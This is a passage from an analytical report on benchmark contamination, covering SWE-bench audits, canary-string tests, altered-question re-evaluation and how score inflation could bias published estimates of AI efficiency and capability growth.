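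GPT-5 could see the official repairs and could have revealed them, so OpenAI had another model check for this and reviewed the strongest examples by hand. Earlier researchers also found that leading models reproduce SWE-bench's official repairs far more often than they reproduce similar code from outside the benchmark, according to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026).

Published evidence shows that three models from late 2025 had been exposed to some SWE-bench Verified tasks. It doesn't show how many points each gained as a result or whether older models had been exposed to fewer tasks, so it doesn't fully support OpenAI's conclusion that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it. BenchChecker's results, which covered models from 2023 to 2025, suggested that contamination had made progress on this benchmark look slightly smaller than it was.

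Later scores give more reason for suspicion. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% by September, which means it failed only 15 of the 500 tasks. It must therefore have passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 tasks that the audit had judged faulty. A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The remaining 13 points must come from tasks whose faults, according to OpenAI, made them extremely difficult or impossible.

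This could be because models had memorised the repairs or guessed well about the tests, and some of the faults may have been less serious than the engineers thought. OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, as Ganhotra points out. Outsiders therefore cannot rescore old and new models on the sound tasks alone to see how much of the trend depends on the faulty ones.

### SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended instead, has longer tasks from a wider range of public and private projects. When OpenAI tested models for leaks from this benchmark, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete official fix.

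SWE-Bench Pro's creators deliberately made it harder than Verified, so it was not a matched refresh. Codesota's *SWE-bench* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored over 70% on Verified but only about 23% on Pro. Most of this fall could be due to difficulty, so it is not an estimate of inflation. Joining the two series would make coding ability appear to collapse when the benchmark changed and then recover within eight months, as the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

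OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that followed. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these in detail and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. Since nobody gave the unflagged tasks the same detailed review, the true share could be higher.

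Scores come out too low when tests are too strict and too high when tests check too little. By the engineers' count, at least 14 points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks. They judged inadequate checking to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, so at least about 5 of those 14 points must have come from tasks with other main faults, such as missing or misleading instructions.

Even so, broken tasks cannot explain most of the rise. Even if the model that scored 80.3% passed every broken task, the sound tasks it solved made up at least 46% of the whole benchmark, twice the earlier model's total score. Leaked solutions to sound tasks may have inflated that gain. As Ganhotra notes, Anthropic reported in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 launch that its memorisation checks had flagged some problems in both Verified and Pro. Running old and new models on matched private tasks would help separate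 the effect of leaks from real improvement.

OpenAI now recommends that experienced developers write test tasks from scratch instead of taking them from past repairs. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* follows this approach, and the same experts write both its tasks and its marking criteria. No old project contains an official repair that the model could have seen, and the experts can make sure that the tests match the instructions.

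### What new questions leave in place

A refresh removes only the inflation tied to particular questions. In the first example, suppose 8 of the newer model's 73 points on the new questions came from practice on similar ones. The same practice would probably have added about 8 points to its score on the old questions, so the drop would still be 7 points. In experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, soft contamination sometimes raised scores on unseen questions from the same benchmark just as much. The two-by-two comparison therefore tends to underestimate the total growth in inflation when newer models have had more such practice.

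A private question set becomes less private each time someone tests a commercial model on it. Outsiders also cannot check a private set for faulty questions, and such checks revealed many of the problems with the public coding benchmarks.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked at whether keeping questions private makes a benchmark last longer. They studied 60 text benchmarks and called one saturated when the leading models' scores were too close together to tell apart and near the highest level observed. They measured this with the index

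S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

The saturation index S is 1 when the top five models are tied and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. S was 0.7 or more for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and those with more questions tended to be less saturated. Saturation did not differ meaningfully between the 52 public benchmarks and the 8 private ones.

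Eight private benchmarks are few for such a comparison. If 4 of the 8 were saturated, the 95% interval for the underlying rate would run from about 16% to 84%, so private benchmarks could last considerably longer or shorter than public ones without the difference showing up in the study. The index also depends on an unusual choice. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error as if each benchmark had only the square root of its actual number of questions. For a benchmark with 10,000 questions, a best score of 90% and a fifth-best of 87.5%, this gives an index of about 0.7, which counts as highly saturated, whereas using the full number of questions would give almost 0. However, the ranking of benchmarks changed little when the researchers varied this choice.

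The result suggests that secrecy alone won't keep a benchmark useful for long, since models can reach the top of a private test by improving or by training on similar tasks. It doesn't show that leaks are harmless, because saturation measures how close the leading models' scores are to one another, not how inflated they are. Five models that have all mastered a subject will saturate a test without any inflation, and a badly contaminated model can score far above its rivals on a test that is far from saturated. A private benchmark and a public one could therefore saturate at the same speed even if only the public one had inflated scores.

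## Canary strings and altered questions

Writing a matched set of new questions is expensive. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPQA's 448 questions cost more than $120,000 to produce. Researchers therefore also use two cheaper checks. The first is a canary string, a unique random string in a benchmark's files, which can show that a model has trained on text from those files. Researchers can also test the model on altered versions of the old questions to estimate how many points that exposure added to its score.

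### The canary test

Besides helping developers filter out benchmark files, a canary string allows a statistical test, because a model that has never encountered a random string should find it no more likely than other strings generated in the same way. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, designed such a test for copyright holders. For a benchmark it has four steps:

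1. Before publication, generate a random string and put it in every file.
2. When a model comes out, calculate its loss on the string. This is the average of −ln(p) over the string's tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token. A lower loss means the model finds the string more likely.
3. Generate many other strings of the same length in the same way, and calculate the model's loss on each.
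4. Rank all the strings by loss. The p-value is the real string's rank divided by the total number of strings.

If the real string has the lowest loss among 1,000 strings (itself and 999 comparison strings), the p-value is 1/1,000, or 0.001. If 29 comparison strings have a lower loss, the p-value is 30/1,000, or 0.03, so a model with no exposure would do at least this well 3% of the time. A survey of many models needs a strict threshold because, among 40 models with no exposure, a threshold of 0.05 would wrongly flag two on average, while 0.001 would flag 0.04.

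Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, prove that the rate of false alarms can't exceed these figures, whatever else the model trained on. The proof requires that the string was chosen at random and didn't influence any other training text. Most tests of whether a model trained on a given text have no such guarantee. Measuring how surprising a low loss is would require retraining the model without the text, which outsiders can't do. Some researchers instead compare old text with text written after the model's training, but the two can differ in style and subject, so a lower loss on the old text may not mean the model trained on it.

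With 999 comparisons, the p-value can't go below 0.001, so slight memorization and perfect recall can give the same result. To measure how strongly a model had memorized the string, Wei and colleagues also counted how many standard deviations the real string's loss was below the average. In small models trained on 100 million tokens, this distance grew with the length of the string and the number of marked documents, although marking more than 200 documents added little. The string was harder to detect with more training data and easier to detect in larger models.

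They also tested BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on long random-looking codes that already appeared in its training data. They could reliably detect codes that occurred more than 90 times. A canary in a few rarely copied files could therefore go undetected in a model of that size.

### Models that reproduce the BIG-bench canary

Many commercial models return only text, so outsiders can't calculate the loss, but they can still ask the model for the string. A correct answer is strong evidence of exposure, since the chance of guessing even ten hexadecimal digits is about one in a trillion.

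The best-known canary belongs to BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests from 2022. The LessWrong post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists five models that have reproduced it: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (jmason.ie, 2024) reports that GPT-4's base version also recalled large pieces of code from several of the 19 tasks tested, including a simple arithmetic task. In 2023, OpenAI had reported BIG-bench contamination in GPT-4, as Roberts, Thakur and colleagues noted in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (2024).

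*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* took Gemini's ability to reproduce the BIG-bench canary string as a sign that Google had probably trained on a wide range of benchmark data. But other benchmarks include the same string in their own canaries, and blog posts about AI testing contain it too, so a model can learn it without training on any BIG-bench questions. Google's Dave Orr confirmed that the company doesn't filter out canary strings and uses other methods to remove benchmarks. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini said that Google searches for the text of the questions, which also catches copies without a canary.

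The post's author thinks that Google should use both filters. A search for known questions can't find benchmarks that nobody thought to include. It also can't find a page where ornithologists discuss the answer to a benchmark question about hummingbirds. Filtering by canary would probably miss that page too, because the ornithologists are unlikely to have added one.

A model that doesn't reproduce the canary string may still have been trained on the questions. People often copy questions to forums and code repositories without the string, and a developer can delete it while keeping the rest of the file. Testers who can only prompt the model for the string may also miss exposure if the model has not retained the string or refuses to output it.

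Some benchmark authors now state in advance what would count as a positive result. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests AI agents for discrimination, searches a model's output for an exact copy of its canary and then for close matches, such as a copy with a changed character or a missing end. The same string marks both the public repository and the unpublished questions, so when a model reproduces it, the authors infer that the unpublished questions leaked only if the model's developers never had access to the repository. This is hard to establish, and the string could also have come from the paper, which prints it. A separate, unpublished string for the unpublished questions would avoid the problem.

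### Asking a model to complete the test

*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) describes a related test for models that give only text, which uses the questions themselves. The tester tells the model which dataset and which part of it a question comes from, and gives the question's opening words. If the model completes the question exactly or almost exactly, the tester counts the question as seen. OpenAI also tried to get models to reproduce parts of SWE-bench Verified over several turns of conversation.

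The strength of this evidence depends on how many other continuations would have been plausible. Zhang and colleagues give a rough bound for the false-alarm rate:

false-alarm rate ≲ number of prompts tried / number of equally plausible continuations

If the tester tries 20 prompts and a million continuations are equally plausible, the chance of a match by luck is about 1 in 50,000. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" proves nothing, because there is only one obvious continuation. The most convincing matches are long, unusual passages that follow short prompts.

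Negative results are much weaker evidence. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 50 papers on detecting contamination and tested three common assumptions about how a model treats text it has seen. On data used in pretraining, methods based on these assumptions could do no better than random guessing. The review also cites several studies in which models could not reproduce text they had trained on unless it had appeared many times.

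Bordt and colleagues found that models also forget leaked questions as training continues. The models in *Hubble* (2025), a suite built to study memorization, began to forget test examples once these stopped appearing in the training data, even though each had appeared 256 times. A model can therefore fail a recall test on questions it trained on.

Recall tests can still be informative when testers run the same test on successive models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* includes a more direct recall test in its comparison of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. Researchers asked both models to list their instructions for 66 Terminal-Bench tasks. According to an AI judge, K3 listed rules found only in the hidden tests for 6 tasks, and K3.1 Pro did so for 34. The study also describes an experiment in which Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task file to contradict one of these rules. K3.1 kept following the old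 rule, which a lucky guess about a sensible rule would not explain.

*From Small to Large* (2026) tested how well twelve models could answer medical questions and reconstruct them. On multiple-choice questions, the models scored an average of 7.4 points higher on those they could reconstruct. If that whole gap were inflation, and the share of questions models could reconstruct rose from 30% to 50% between generations, score inflation would grow by about 1.5 points. The real figure could be lower, since questions with familiar wording may also be easier.

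The study also compared a larger and a smaller model from each of six providers. The questions that only the larger model got right were 6.5 points less likely to be reconstructable than that model's questions overall. This is evidence against the idea that larger models score higher mainly by recalling more questions. However, the questions that a smaller model gets wrong may be longer or more unusual, which would make them harder to reconstruct.

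### Ways to alter a question

Perturbed re-evaluation tests a model on altered versions of the questions and compares its score with the original one. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for the area of a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5. Half the product of the two shorter sides gives 6. A tester could alter this question in several ways:

- Change the numbers to 5, 12 and 13, so that the same method gives 30.
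- Reword the question without changing the triangle.
- Put the answer options in a different order.
- Change the sides to 5, 12 and 14. The triangle no longer has a right angle, so the old method gives the wrong answer.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) used the first approach on GSM8K, turning 100 questions into templates and generating 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The 25 models tested generally did worse on the new versions, which the paper took as a sign that models' reasoning was limited.

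Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of these models and found a statistically significant drop in only 8. They fitted the equation

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × altered + u(template)

Here, altered is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, so b measures the effect of the change. The term u lets each template have its own difficulty. To estimate the error in b, the researchers repeatedly drew templates at random, with replacement, and refitted the equation. Treating the 5,000 altered questions as independent would have made the results look far more precise than they were.

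They also found that the altered questions tended to contain larger numbers. To measure this, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question. For example, a question with 12, 40 and 300 gets 5.2, and one with 25, 90 and 800 gets 6.3. When they included this measure in the equation, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models, so some of the apparent loss may have come from harder arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues thought only two of the models seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data.

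A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, because 100 templates are too few to detect a small drop. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which used altered GSM8K questions for a different purpose, found that precision depended on the number of templates rather than the number of versions of each. If a model solves 80% of 100 original questions, that score has a standard error of 4 points, and adding altered versions doesn't reduce it. With 1,000 templates, the standard error would be about 1.3 points.

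*MATH-Perturb* (2025) altered some of the hardest problems in MATH. Its simple version made small changes that left the original method valid, as with the 5–12–13 triangle, while its hard version made the original method fail, as with the 5–12–14 triangle. The hard version can expose a model that applies a remembered solution without checking whether it fits. But its problems are also somewhat more complex, as *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) notes, so a model that had never seen the originals might do worse on them too.

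In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), small changes to the conditions of elementary problems cut scores by more than 50% on average, and often by more than 60% for the best models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Some of the altered problems had no solution. Because models might mistake a changed condition for a typo and answer the question they thought the user had intended, the researchers also tried a prompt that said the problem was correct and asked the model to answer it exactly as written. Models that did well on the original problems also tended to do well on the altered ones, with a correlation of 0.72, so the changes did not erase differences in ability.

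### How much memory an alteration removes

Sun and colleagues tested 20 ways of altering questions on models they had contaminated themselves. They started with 14 models and kept the 10 that showed no sign of contamination in any of three detection tests. They then trained these models on five benchmarks, either mixing the questions into 20,000 ordinary examples or using the questions alone for three passes.

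The table shows averages of two measures for MMLU with the milder contamination. Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, for the original and altered versions. Contamination resistance is the share of altered questions on which the model gets the same result before and after it trains on the originals.

| Version of the questions | Fidelity | Resistance |
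|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 88.2% |
| Synonyms | 93.5% | 88.8% |
| Translation into Chinese | 76.1% | 88.0% |
| Several changes to questions and options | 68.6% | 90.1% |
| New questions about the same basic facts | 65.5% | 97.1% |

Replacing words with synonyms hardly helped. Training on the original questions changed the results for 11.8% of the originals and 11.2% of the versions with synonyms. Writing new questions about the same facts reduced the share of changed results to 2.9%. However, even a model that had not been trained on the originals got different results on more than a third of the new questions, so they no longer measured quite the same thing. None of the 16 methods meant to preserve a question's meaning significantly improved resistance to contamination on all five benchmarks, although some worked well on particular ones. On RepliQA, which asks about invented people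 and places, translating the questions into Chinese raised resistance from 70.9% to 96.6%.

If models keep most of their advantage from memorization when questions are reworded, a small drop in score on reworded questions is weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found few cases in which a model did well on an original question and badly on its paraphrases, and inferred that there was little contamination. Contaminated models could show the same pattern if they recognized the paraphrases.

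The altered questions can also leak. GSM-Symbolic's templates come from public GSM8K questions, and the altered versions have been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on both. Their scores would then drop less from the original questions to the altered ones, even though their scores on the originals were at least as inflated as those of older models.

### Drops in newer and older models

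Very few studies report how much scores drop on altered questions for enough generations of models to show a trend. *LastingBench* (2025) revised questions from several benchmarks and found especially large drops for some newer models. Scores fell by 27% for Claude 3 Haiku on HotpotQA, which asks questions that require several facts, and by 30% for the Qwen 3 series on a similar benchmark. The study suggests that newer models had more exposure to the original questions.

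Its results don't establish this. HotpotQA dates from 2018, so all of these models could have trained on it. The largest drop on that benchmark was 30%, for DeepSeek-V3. The researchers had used DeepSeek-R1, which shares V3's base model, to find leaked questions. This probably selected questions that V3 had memorized particularly well, which could have made its drop larger than those of unrelated models.

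*AlgoBench* (2026) instead compared problems of different ages. GPT-4o solved 82.4% of the original programming problems from 2020 and 63.8% of those from 2024. The gap in scores between original and altered problems was 38.2 points for the 2020 problems and 23.1 points for the 2024 ones. If the models had seen few of the 2024 problems, most of the 23-point gap must come from the altered versions being harder, and the additional 15 points on the 2020 problems would be a better estimate of inflation than the full 38-point gap. That estimate could be too low if some models had also trained on the 2024 problems, or too high if the 2020 problems were easier and so left more room for scores to fall. The comparison shows how inflation varies with the age of the problems, but not how it varies with the release date of the model.

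More recent models still lose points on altered tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two of them on MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from DeepSWE. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. With only 89 tasks, the 2.5-point difference between the drops could easily be due to chance. The comparison included no older models, so it doesn't show whether earlier generations dropped more or less.

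The only results here that cover a long series of model release dates come from removing suspect tasks instead of altering them. Wu and colleagues' BenchChecker study found smaller relative losses for newer models. None of these results support a general claim that score inflation is growing or shrinking.

### Separating inflation from difficulty

As with new questions, a drop in scores on altered questions combines the loss of score inflation with the effect of any change in difficulty or quality. Sun and colleagues give examples of both kinds of change. One original question asked for the products of a reaction between hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide. The altered version asked how this reaction compared with other neutralization reactions, which is much harder. Another question asked at what age people can vote. The altered version added "in the United States", which made the original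 answer wrong.

People can help find such faults. A tester can randomly assign the original questions to one group and the altered ones to another. If the first group averages 90% and the second 84%, the altered questions are probably harder or faulty, since neither group had seen the questions before. Both groups can also point out questions with missing information or wrong answers. But people and models don't find the same changes difficult. Slightly larger numbers make little difference to someone with a calculator, so this check might have missed the problem with GSM-Symbolic.

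A model that hasn't seen the benchmark provides a more direct comparison. Suppose this clean model scores 70% on the original questions and 65% on the altered ones, while a suspect model scores 80% and 68%. On the logit scale, the altered questions are 0.23 units harder for the clean model. Adding 0.23 units to the suspect model's 68% gives an estimate of about 73% for its score on the originals without exposure. The estimated inflation is therefore about 7 points, smaller than the suspect model's 12-point drop between the two versions. This assumes that the alteration removed the whole advantage from memory and made the questions harder by the same amount for both models.

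Clean models are hard to find. Sun and colleagues screened theirs with the kinds of test that Fu and colleagues found unreliable, so some may have already seen the benchmark questions. RepliQA is safer because its questions are about fictional entities and came out only in December 2024. For older benchmarks, researchers could use models trained on fully public data, after searching that data for exact and reworded copies of the questions.

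When there is no clean model, testers can still check whether an alteration tends to raise or lower scores. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) added context to statistics questions from MMLU and had 26 models answer each version 30 times. The changes in the number of correct answers centred near zero for all the models, so the added text did not seem to help or mislead them overall. This supports using the alteration to measure consistency, but it doesn't show that the models were clean, since they may still have remembered the questions despite the added context.

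### Using the results in a trend

As with a held-out refresh, researchers can correct the original trend by subtracting the growth in the drops. Suppose four models came out a year apart and, after subtracting the change in difficulty, their drops are 4, 5, 8 and 9 points. A least-squares line through them rises by 1.8 points a year. If the uncorrected scores rose by 10 points a year, the corrected rate is 8.2 points a year.

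Errors in the drops carry over to the correction. If each drop has an independent standard error of 3 points, the slope of 1.8 has a standard error of 1.3. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 4.4, so the corrected rate could be from 5.6 to 10.8 points a year, even before allowing for error in the original trend. When all models answer the same questions, their errors aren't independent, but researchers can account for this by resampling the question templates for all the models at once and recalculating the correction each time.

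This interval doesn't include errors in the method itself. If the alteration removes only half the advantage from memory, inflation grew by 3.6 points a year and the corrected rate should be 6.4. If newer models handle unfamiliar wording better, their scores will drop less for reasons unrelated to contamination, and the correction will again be too small. Like a refresh, altering the questions may also miss inflation from practice on the same kind of task.

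Canary results can enter the analysis as a variable for each model:

score = a + b × release date + c × exposed + error

Here, exposed is 1 if the model shows evidence of having seen the benchmark and 0 otherwise. This can be a useful check, but c may include more than the points that exposure added, because exposed models may also be larger or come from developers with better training methods. If every model in the sample is exposed, c can't be estimated separately from a. If all the newer models are exposed and none of the older ones are, it will be hard to tell a jump in inflation from a jump in ability with this equation.

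Even a perfectly accurate canary test would not be enough to correct the slope. Of two models that know the string, one could have gained 1 point from having seen the test questions and the other 15, but the variable would be 1 for both. GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, both reproduced the BIG-bench canary, but score inflation could have grown, shrunk or stayed the same between them.

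The sensitivity of the test can also change over time. Larger models memorize strings more easily, so a larger new model might reproduce a canary that a smaller old one had also seen but could not recall. Exposure would then seem to have increased even though it had only become easier to detect. Conversely, if developers start removing files that contain canaries but miss unmarked copies of the same questions, exposure will seem to fall while the scores remain inflated.

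## What published estimates of efficiency and capability growth can bear

The main published estimates of AI progress use benchmark scores that nobody has corrected for time-varying bias. A growing bias would distort some estimates more than others, because they measure different things and convert scores into growth rates differently. Their central figures for how fast the cost of a given ability falls range from about threefold to 57-fold a year.

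### The main estimates

Ho and colleagues give three estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Their main approach, which separates the effect of training compute from that of better methods, implies a sixfold fall each year among models that set capability records, and about a ninefold fall among models that were the most capable for their compute.

As a check, Ho and colleagues also directly measured how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability fell. They sorted models into narrow bands of capability and compared the first model in each band with later models that reached the same band with less compute. The rates ranged from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold. They considered this method unreliable. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute.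 At that rate, efficiency would improve 240-million-fold in a year.

Scher preferred the direct method because the main one takes k, the return to compute, from only 12 Llama models. The direct method gave a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of 57-fold on the Artificial Analysis index. Scher's own estimate, which also drew on other research, was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

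Much of the gap between the median of 16 and the weighted average of 57 comes from the 45-point threshold, where six models released within seven months produce a fall of almost 30,000-fold a year. Without that threshold, the weighted average would be about 25. Shah suspected that the results depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which many people think used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher repeated the analysis without those two models, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. Shah then withdrew the objection.

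*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measured the price of running a model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens the model used by archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It then estimated how fast the price of reaching a given score fell, excluding any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one. That price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 a year on the mock AIME.

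Part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and from competition between companies. To isolate the effect of better methods, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can offer, so their prices should stay close to cost. After they divided out the yearly improvement in hardware, the remaining fall was about threefold a year on both benchmarks.

| Estimate | What falls | Central yearly factor | Range |
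|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, record-setting models | Training compute | 6 | 1–50 |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | Training compute | 9 | 3–40 |
| Ho and colleagues, direct method | Training compute | 10 | 2–400 |
| Scher | Training compute | 16 or 57 | 2–200 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all causes | Price of answers | 5–10 | 2–26 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, better methods | Price of answers | 3 | 1–8 |

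The ranges represent different things. Scher's range is a personal judgement, the direct method's range is the spread between capability bands, and the others combine statistical intervals from several fits.

The threefold fall in prices doesn't contradict the sixfold fall in training compute, because the cost of running a model and the compute needed to train it can fall at different rates, as they did between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B. The estimates are also subject to different errors.

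| Source of error | Ho and colleagues | Scher | Gundlach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination and training on the test task | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Favourable test settings | Exposed, because they keep each model's highest score | Less exposed, because one company runs most of the tests | Less exposed, because Epoch AI ran the tests |
| Longer answers | Count as better methods | Count as better methods | Included in the price |
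| Missing post-training compute | Exposed | Exposed | Not directly exposed |
| Dependence on a few models | Three Llama families determine k | Three to eight models determine most lines | 13 to 53 data points per benchmark |

Including the price of longer answers makes a large difference on GPQA Diamond. Among the best-value models, scores rose by 1.30 logits a year, but by only 0.68 when Gundlach and colleagues held the price constant. On the mock AIME, the annual gain fell only from 2.6 to 2.2 logits. But the GPQA result depends on the choice of models, since scores among the seven record-setters rose by 1.0 logits a year whether or not the price was held constant.

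The threefold figure also depends on that choice. When Gundlach and colleagues used all open-weight models instead of only the best-value ones, the price of a given GPQA score fell just 1.2-fold a year, less than the improvement in hardware alone. They note that developers build many models for other purposes, such as speed, so their prices may not reflect the lowest possible price for a given score.

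In a controlled experiment, researchers can measure compute directly and don't need market prices. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with a typical public recipe and dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

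That rate covers only pretraining at a tiny scale. It may still be inflated, because Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. If newer datasets contain more exam-style text, part of the gain from data comes from training on the test task.

### Why an index does not average out shared inflation

Ho and colleagues fitted the S-shaped curves described earlier to 1,324 benchmark scores. Predicted scores depend only on the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every capability and difficulty value would leave the predictions unchanged. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI's public index rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

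Combining benchmarks reduces unrelated errors. Suppose a model's score inflation on each benchmark has an independent part with a standard deviation of 4 points and a part that is the same on every benchmark. Averaging four benchmarks, the minimum for a model in this dataset, cuts the standard deviation of the independent part to 2 points, and averaging 16 cuts it to 1. The shared part stays the same however many benchmarks the index includes.

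Whether shared inflation raises a model's estimated capability depends on which other models took the benchmark. If a new benchmark inflates scores equally for every model that takes it, the fit lowers the benchmark's estimated difficulty and the capability estimates don't change. But if older models also took the benchmark and only the newer models' scores are inflated, a lower difficulty would predict scores that are too high for the older models, so the fit raises the newer models' capability estimates instead.

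If newer models gain equally on all the benchmarks they share with older models, the curves can fit perfectly even when the scores are biased. These shared benchmarks also tend to be older, so there has been more time for their questions to leak into training data and for developers to optimize for them.

Ho and colleagues refitted the index 100 times after randomly leaving out some of the benchmarks. The median growth rate was 0.54 capability units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. One or two bad benchmarks therefore can't explain the trend, but this check wouldn't detect inflation common to most benchmarks.

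### How much inflation the sixfold estimate can absorb

The following calculation is an illustration, since nobody has measured how fast inflation in the index grows. It uses the sixfold estimate, for which Ho and colleagues give k = 0.168 and a yearly rise in algorithmic quality of 0.297 units. They use natural logarithms to define k, so the yearly factor is exp(0.297 / 0.168), or 5.9.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale and 20 points apart on the public index, so one index point is about 0.042 units. The conversion works reasonably well for other models. It predicts 146.7 for o3, which scored 146.8, and 120.2 for Claude 2, which scored 119.2. If inflation grows by g index points a year, the corrected factor is

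exp((0.297 − 0.042 × g) / 0.168)

Each point of yearly inflation divides the estimate by 1.28. The same division applies to the ninefold estimate.

| Growth in inflation (index points a year) | Share of the index's yearly growth | Sixfold estimate becomes | Ninefold estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 8% | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 15% | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 31% | 2.2 | 3.3 |

Benchmark bias would have to change by about 2.7 index points a year to reduce the sixfold estimate to threefold, and by about 7.1 points a year to eliminate the estimated gain. For a model that scores 50%, one index point corresponds to about one percentage point on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and to more on a steeper benchmark.

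The calculation assumes that inflation leaves k unchanged. With the lower k of 0.12 from the Llama 3.1 family, the published estimate is 20-fold a year, and allowing for 4 points of inflation reduces it to about fivefold. The choice of method changes the estimate even more. When Ho and colleagues estimated k from all models at once, the rate for record-setting models was 2.7-fold. When they fitted compute and release date in one regression, it was about 20-fold. These results differ by a factor of about seven, whereas allowing for 4 points of inflation changes the sixfold estimate by a factor of 2.7.

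Ho and colleagues also tested for benchmark gaming. They compared 9 benchmarks on which leading developers had published scores with 10 on which they had not, all from 2024 or later. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units (about 2.9 index points) higher on the first group. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced a gap that large (the average p-value was 0.22), so the difference could be due to chance.

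Even a real gap would affect the trend only if it changed with release date, which the test did not examine. If the gap grew steadily from zero over two years and averaged 2.9 points, it rose by about 2.9 points a year. If inflation raised the whole index at that rate, correcting for it would cut the estimate from sixfold to 2.9-fold. The actual effect should be smaller because the index also includes benchmarks from the second group, unless those are inflated too.

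The sixfold reduction that equal practice produced on MMLU can't supply a value for g either, because it doesn't refer to a yearly rate.

### The acceleration of 2024

Ho and colleagues found a breakpoint in April 2024, when capability growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, just short of the doubling they had set as the threshold for detecting an acceleration. Epoch AI later repeated the analysis with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, and again found a breakpoint in April 2024, when the growth of the best score rose from 8.3 to 15.5 index points a year.

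Only 17 of those models had set records, so the uncertainty is large. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the interval for its date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. When Epoch AI resampled the data, two connected lines fit better than a single line 80% to 90% of the time, depending on how heavily it penalised the extra complexity. It did not compare them with a smooth exponential curve. Epoch AI tried such curves in its April 2026 study, and several predicted later results about as well as separate lines for reasoning and other models, so the data were not enough to determine a precise rate.

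Steadily growing inflation could explain the whole change only if it grew about 7 points a year faster after April 2024 than before. By November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro set the record, the extra inflation would have reached 11.5 points, more than half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

A single jump in inflation could be smaller. If record-setting models came out at even intervals and the first line stayed in place, a jump of about 8 points when o1 appeared in September 2024 would make the second line steeper by 7 points a year. But growth remained fast after the first reasoning models. The full version of o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 eleven months later, a rate of 12.7 points a year, or about one and a half times the rate before the break. A jump in inflation could explain part of the acceleration, but the rest would require either faster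 growth in ability or inflation that kept growing.

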